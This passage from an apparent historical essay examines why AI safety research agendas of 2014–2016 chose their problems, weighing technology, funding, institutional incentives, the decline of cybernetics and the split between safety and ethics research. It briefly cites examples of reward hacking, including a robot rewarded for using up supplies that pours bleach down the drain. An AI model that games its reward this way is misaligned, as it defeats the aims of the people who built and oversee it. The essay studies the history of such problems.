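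Institutional incentives have received less attention, and for a longer time. Amodei and colleagues explain Goodhart's law with a robot that is rewarded for using up cleaning supplies and so pours bleach down the drain. They discuss the robot's incentives, not those of the company that builds it. Soares and Fallenstein warn in one sentence that competing teams may cut corners. A decade later, LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, still described the institutional side of alignment as comparatively under-theorised.

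LaCroix starts from the principal-agent problem, as Shapiro and Shachter did in 2002, and cites Kerr's work on rewarding the wrong thing. He separates three sources of misalignment: the objective may be wrong, people may not be able to see what the system is doing, and the people it affects may want different things. A hospital robot can therefore have the right objective and let people see what it is doing, yet still serve managers at the expense of patients. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to keep managing such conflicts because no technical design can settle them permanently.

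*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares research agendas and notes that MIRI's 2014 agenda does not directly address AI that serves several stakeholders and does not address the modelling of human thought. MIRI could have drawn on earlier work on both. Cobot had combined the wishes of several users in 2000, and psychologists had spent decades studying how people's choices depart from their aims. But an existing literature was not enough to change what AI researchers studied, since Kerr's article had been famous among management scholars since 1975 without having that effect.

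### Other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is technology. Amodei and colleagues suggest that side effects and reward hacking had received little study because they become serious only when programs are sophisticated and their surroundings are complex. Burden similarly argues that deep learning's growth after 2012 gave researchers an idea of what advanced AI might look like and led to more experiments.

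MIRI's change of direction supports this. Taylor et al. (2016) published a second agenda for the institute, with eight research areas centred on machine learning. The new agenda kept the earlier division between specifying values and tolerating errors. Between the two agendas, two years apart, the old literature had not changed, but machine learning had advanced quickly and many more people were working on it.

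Limited technology only partly explains the delay. Lenat and Sims found reward hacking on the computers of their day, and Ng, Harada and Russell did not need a large computer to prove their theorem about bonuses. Researchers could have studied small versions of the problem decades earlier, but they lacked a capable general system on which to test whether the results carried over, and they had no commercial reason to care.

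Money and publicity also mattered. Burden describes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, together with deep learning, as a rallying cry for talent and funding. The Future of Life Institute's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* gave potential applicants for the institute's grants a long list of topics. Its acknowledgements thank Bostrom for his book and MIRI for its agenda, and its introduction presents the list as continuing efforts such as the AAAI panel of 2008–09. One of the institute's grants supported Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

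A path can be traced from a recent book and agenda to a list of topics, a grant and a researcher. One grant to one of six authors does not show that money determined the choice of problems, since funders also look for people who already want to work on a problem. But the path suggests that a recent, well-publicised book could influence research more easily than an article from 1960.

The decline of cybernetics explains why that article in particular was neglected. John McCarthy later recalled that he chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to separate the field from cybernetics, and students of AI then had less reason to read Wiener. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* (Rodemann and Bailie, 2025) describes a recent revival of Wiener's ideas about feedback in machine learning. One example of such feedback is a forecast that a road will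 be clear, which becomes false when the drivers who hear it all take that road.

Wiener's methods remained in use even as his name was mentioned less. Control engineers kept developing the theory of feedback, and Amodei and colleagues cite several of their results on keeping a system within safe limits. The decline of cybernetics is therefore a better explanation for the absence of a citation to Wiener than for the choice of problems. If the field lost anything through that decline, it was probably the habit of discussing the machine, its operator and its owner together.

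Today that discussion takes place largely in separate groups. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) selected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, compared with about 50 per cent if authors who published only on safety and those who published only on ethics had paired up at random. Five per cent of papers provided more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields.

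Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords and excluded preprints, so the exact figures depend on their method. About half of the authors with at least two papers had keywords from both fields in their work, which makes the division look less complete. More importantly, the data begin in 2020, so they can help explain why safety researchers still give little attention to institutional incentives, but not why three groups chose their problems between 2014 and 2016.

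Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and AI ethics to critical theory, social studies of technology and applied ethics. Wiener, who wrote about misstated purposes as well as employers, generals and unemployment, would fit in both. Wider knowledge of his work might have given the two groups a common starting point, but it would not have removed their disagreement about which harms deserve money and attention first.

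That disagreement affects even practical choices, such as whether to make language models invent fewer facts, an example given by Jha and colleagues. Researchers worried about misinformation have good reason to support this. Unless it comes with other safeguards, those worried about a takeover may object that it makes models more capable. An old text could change such a priority only by changing someone's view of the danger, which is harder than supplying a missing method.

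Critics of the field would ask for a larger change. Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, argue that the ethics of alignment is basically about controlling unintended behaviour, and that this weakens people's ability to make political decisions about how to live with AI. Wiener's complaint about "know-what" and Weizenbaum's objection to giving computers tasks that require wisdom both support raising these political questions. But researchers looking for experiments to run could have read both men and still left such questions to others.

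### How much confidence a counterfactual deserves

Nobody can test whether a different earlier record would have changed research priorities in the 2010s. Reference lists are also an imperfect guide to what researchers knew. An author may leave Simon out because she has never read him, considers his idea common knowledge, or found nothing useful in his work.

For an old text to change a research priority, somebody who sets priorities has to read it, learn something new from it and be able to act on it. Suppose the chances of these steps are 50, 30 and 30 per cent for a general warning like Wiener's. The chance of all three is then 4.5 per cent. For Bainbridge's paper the chances might be 50, 80 and 60 per cent, or 24 per cent overall, because its findings were less familiar to AI researchers and suggested experiments they could run. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how a correct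 and important text can still be unlikely to redirect a field.

Given what happened to Weld and Etzioni's paper, there is perhaps a four in five chance that wider reading alone would have left the main topics of the three agendas unchanged. More attention to human supervisors is the most likely exception. Any judgement about the effect of a continuous community must be much less confident, because such a community would also have trained different people, won different grants and perhaps built different machines. Russell's case makes it plausible that some methods would have arrived earlier, but it doesn't show whether they would have come five years earlier or twenty, or whether anyone would have applied them to the right problem.
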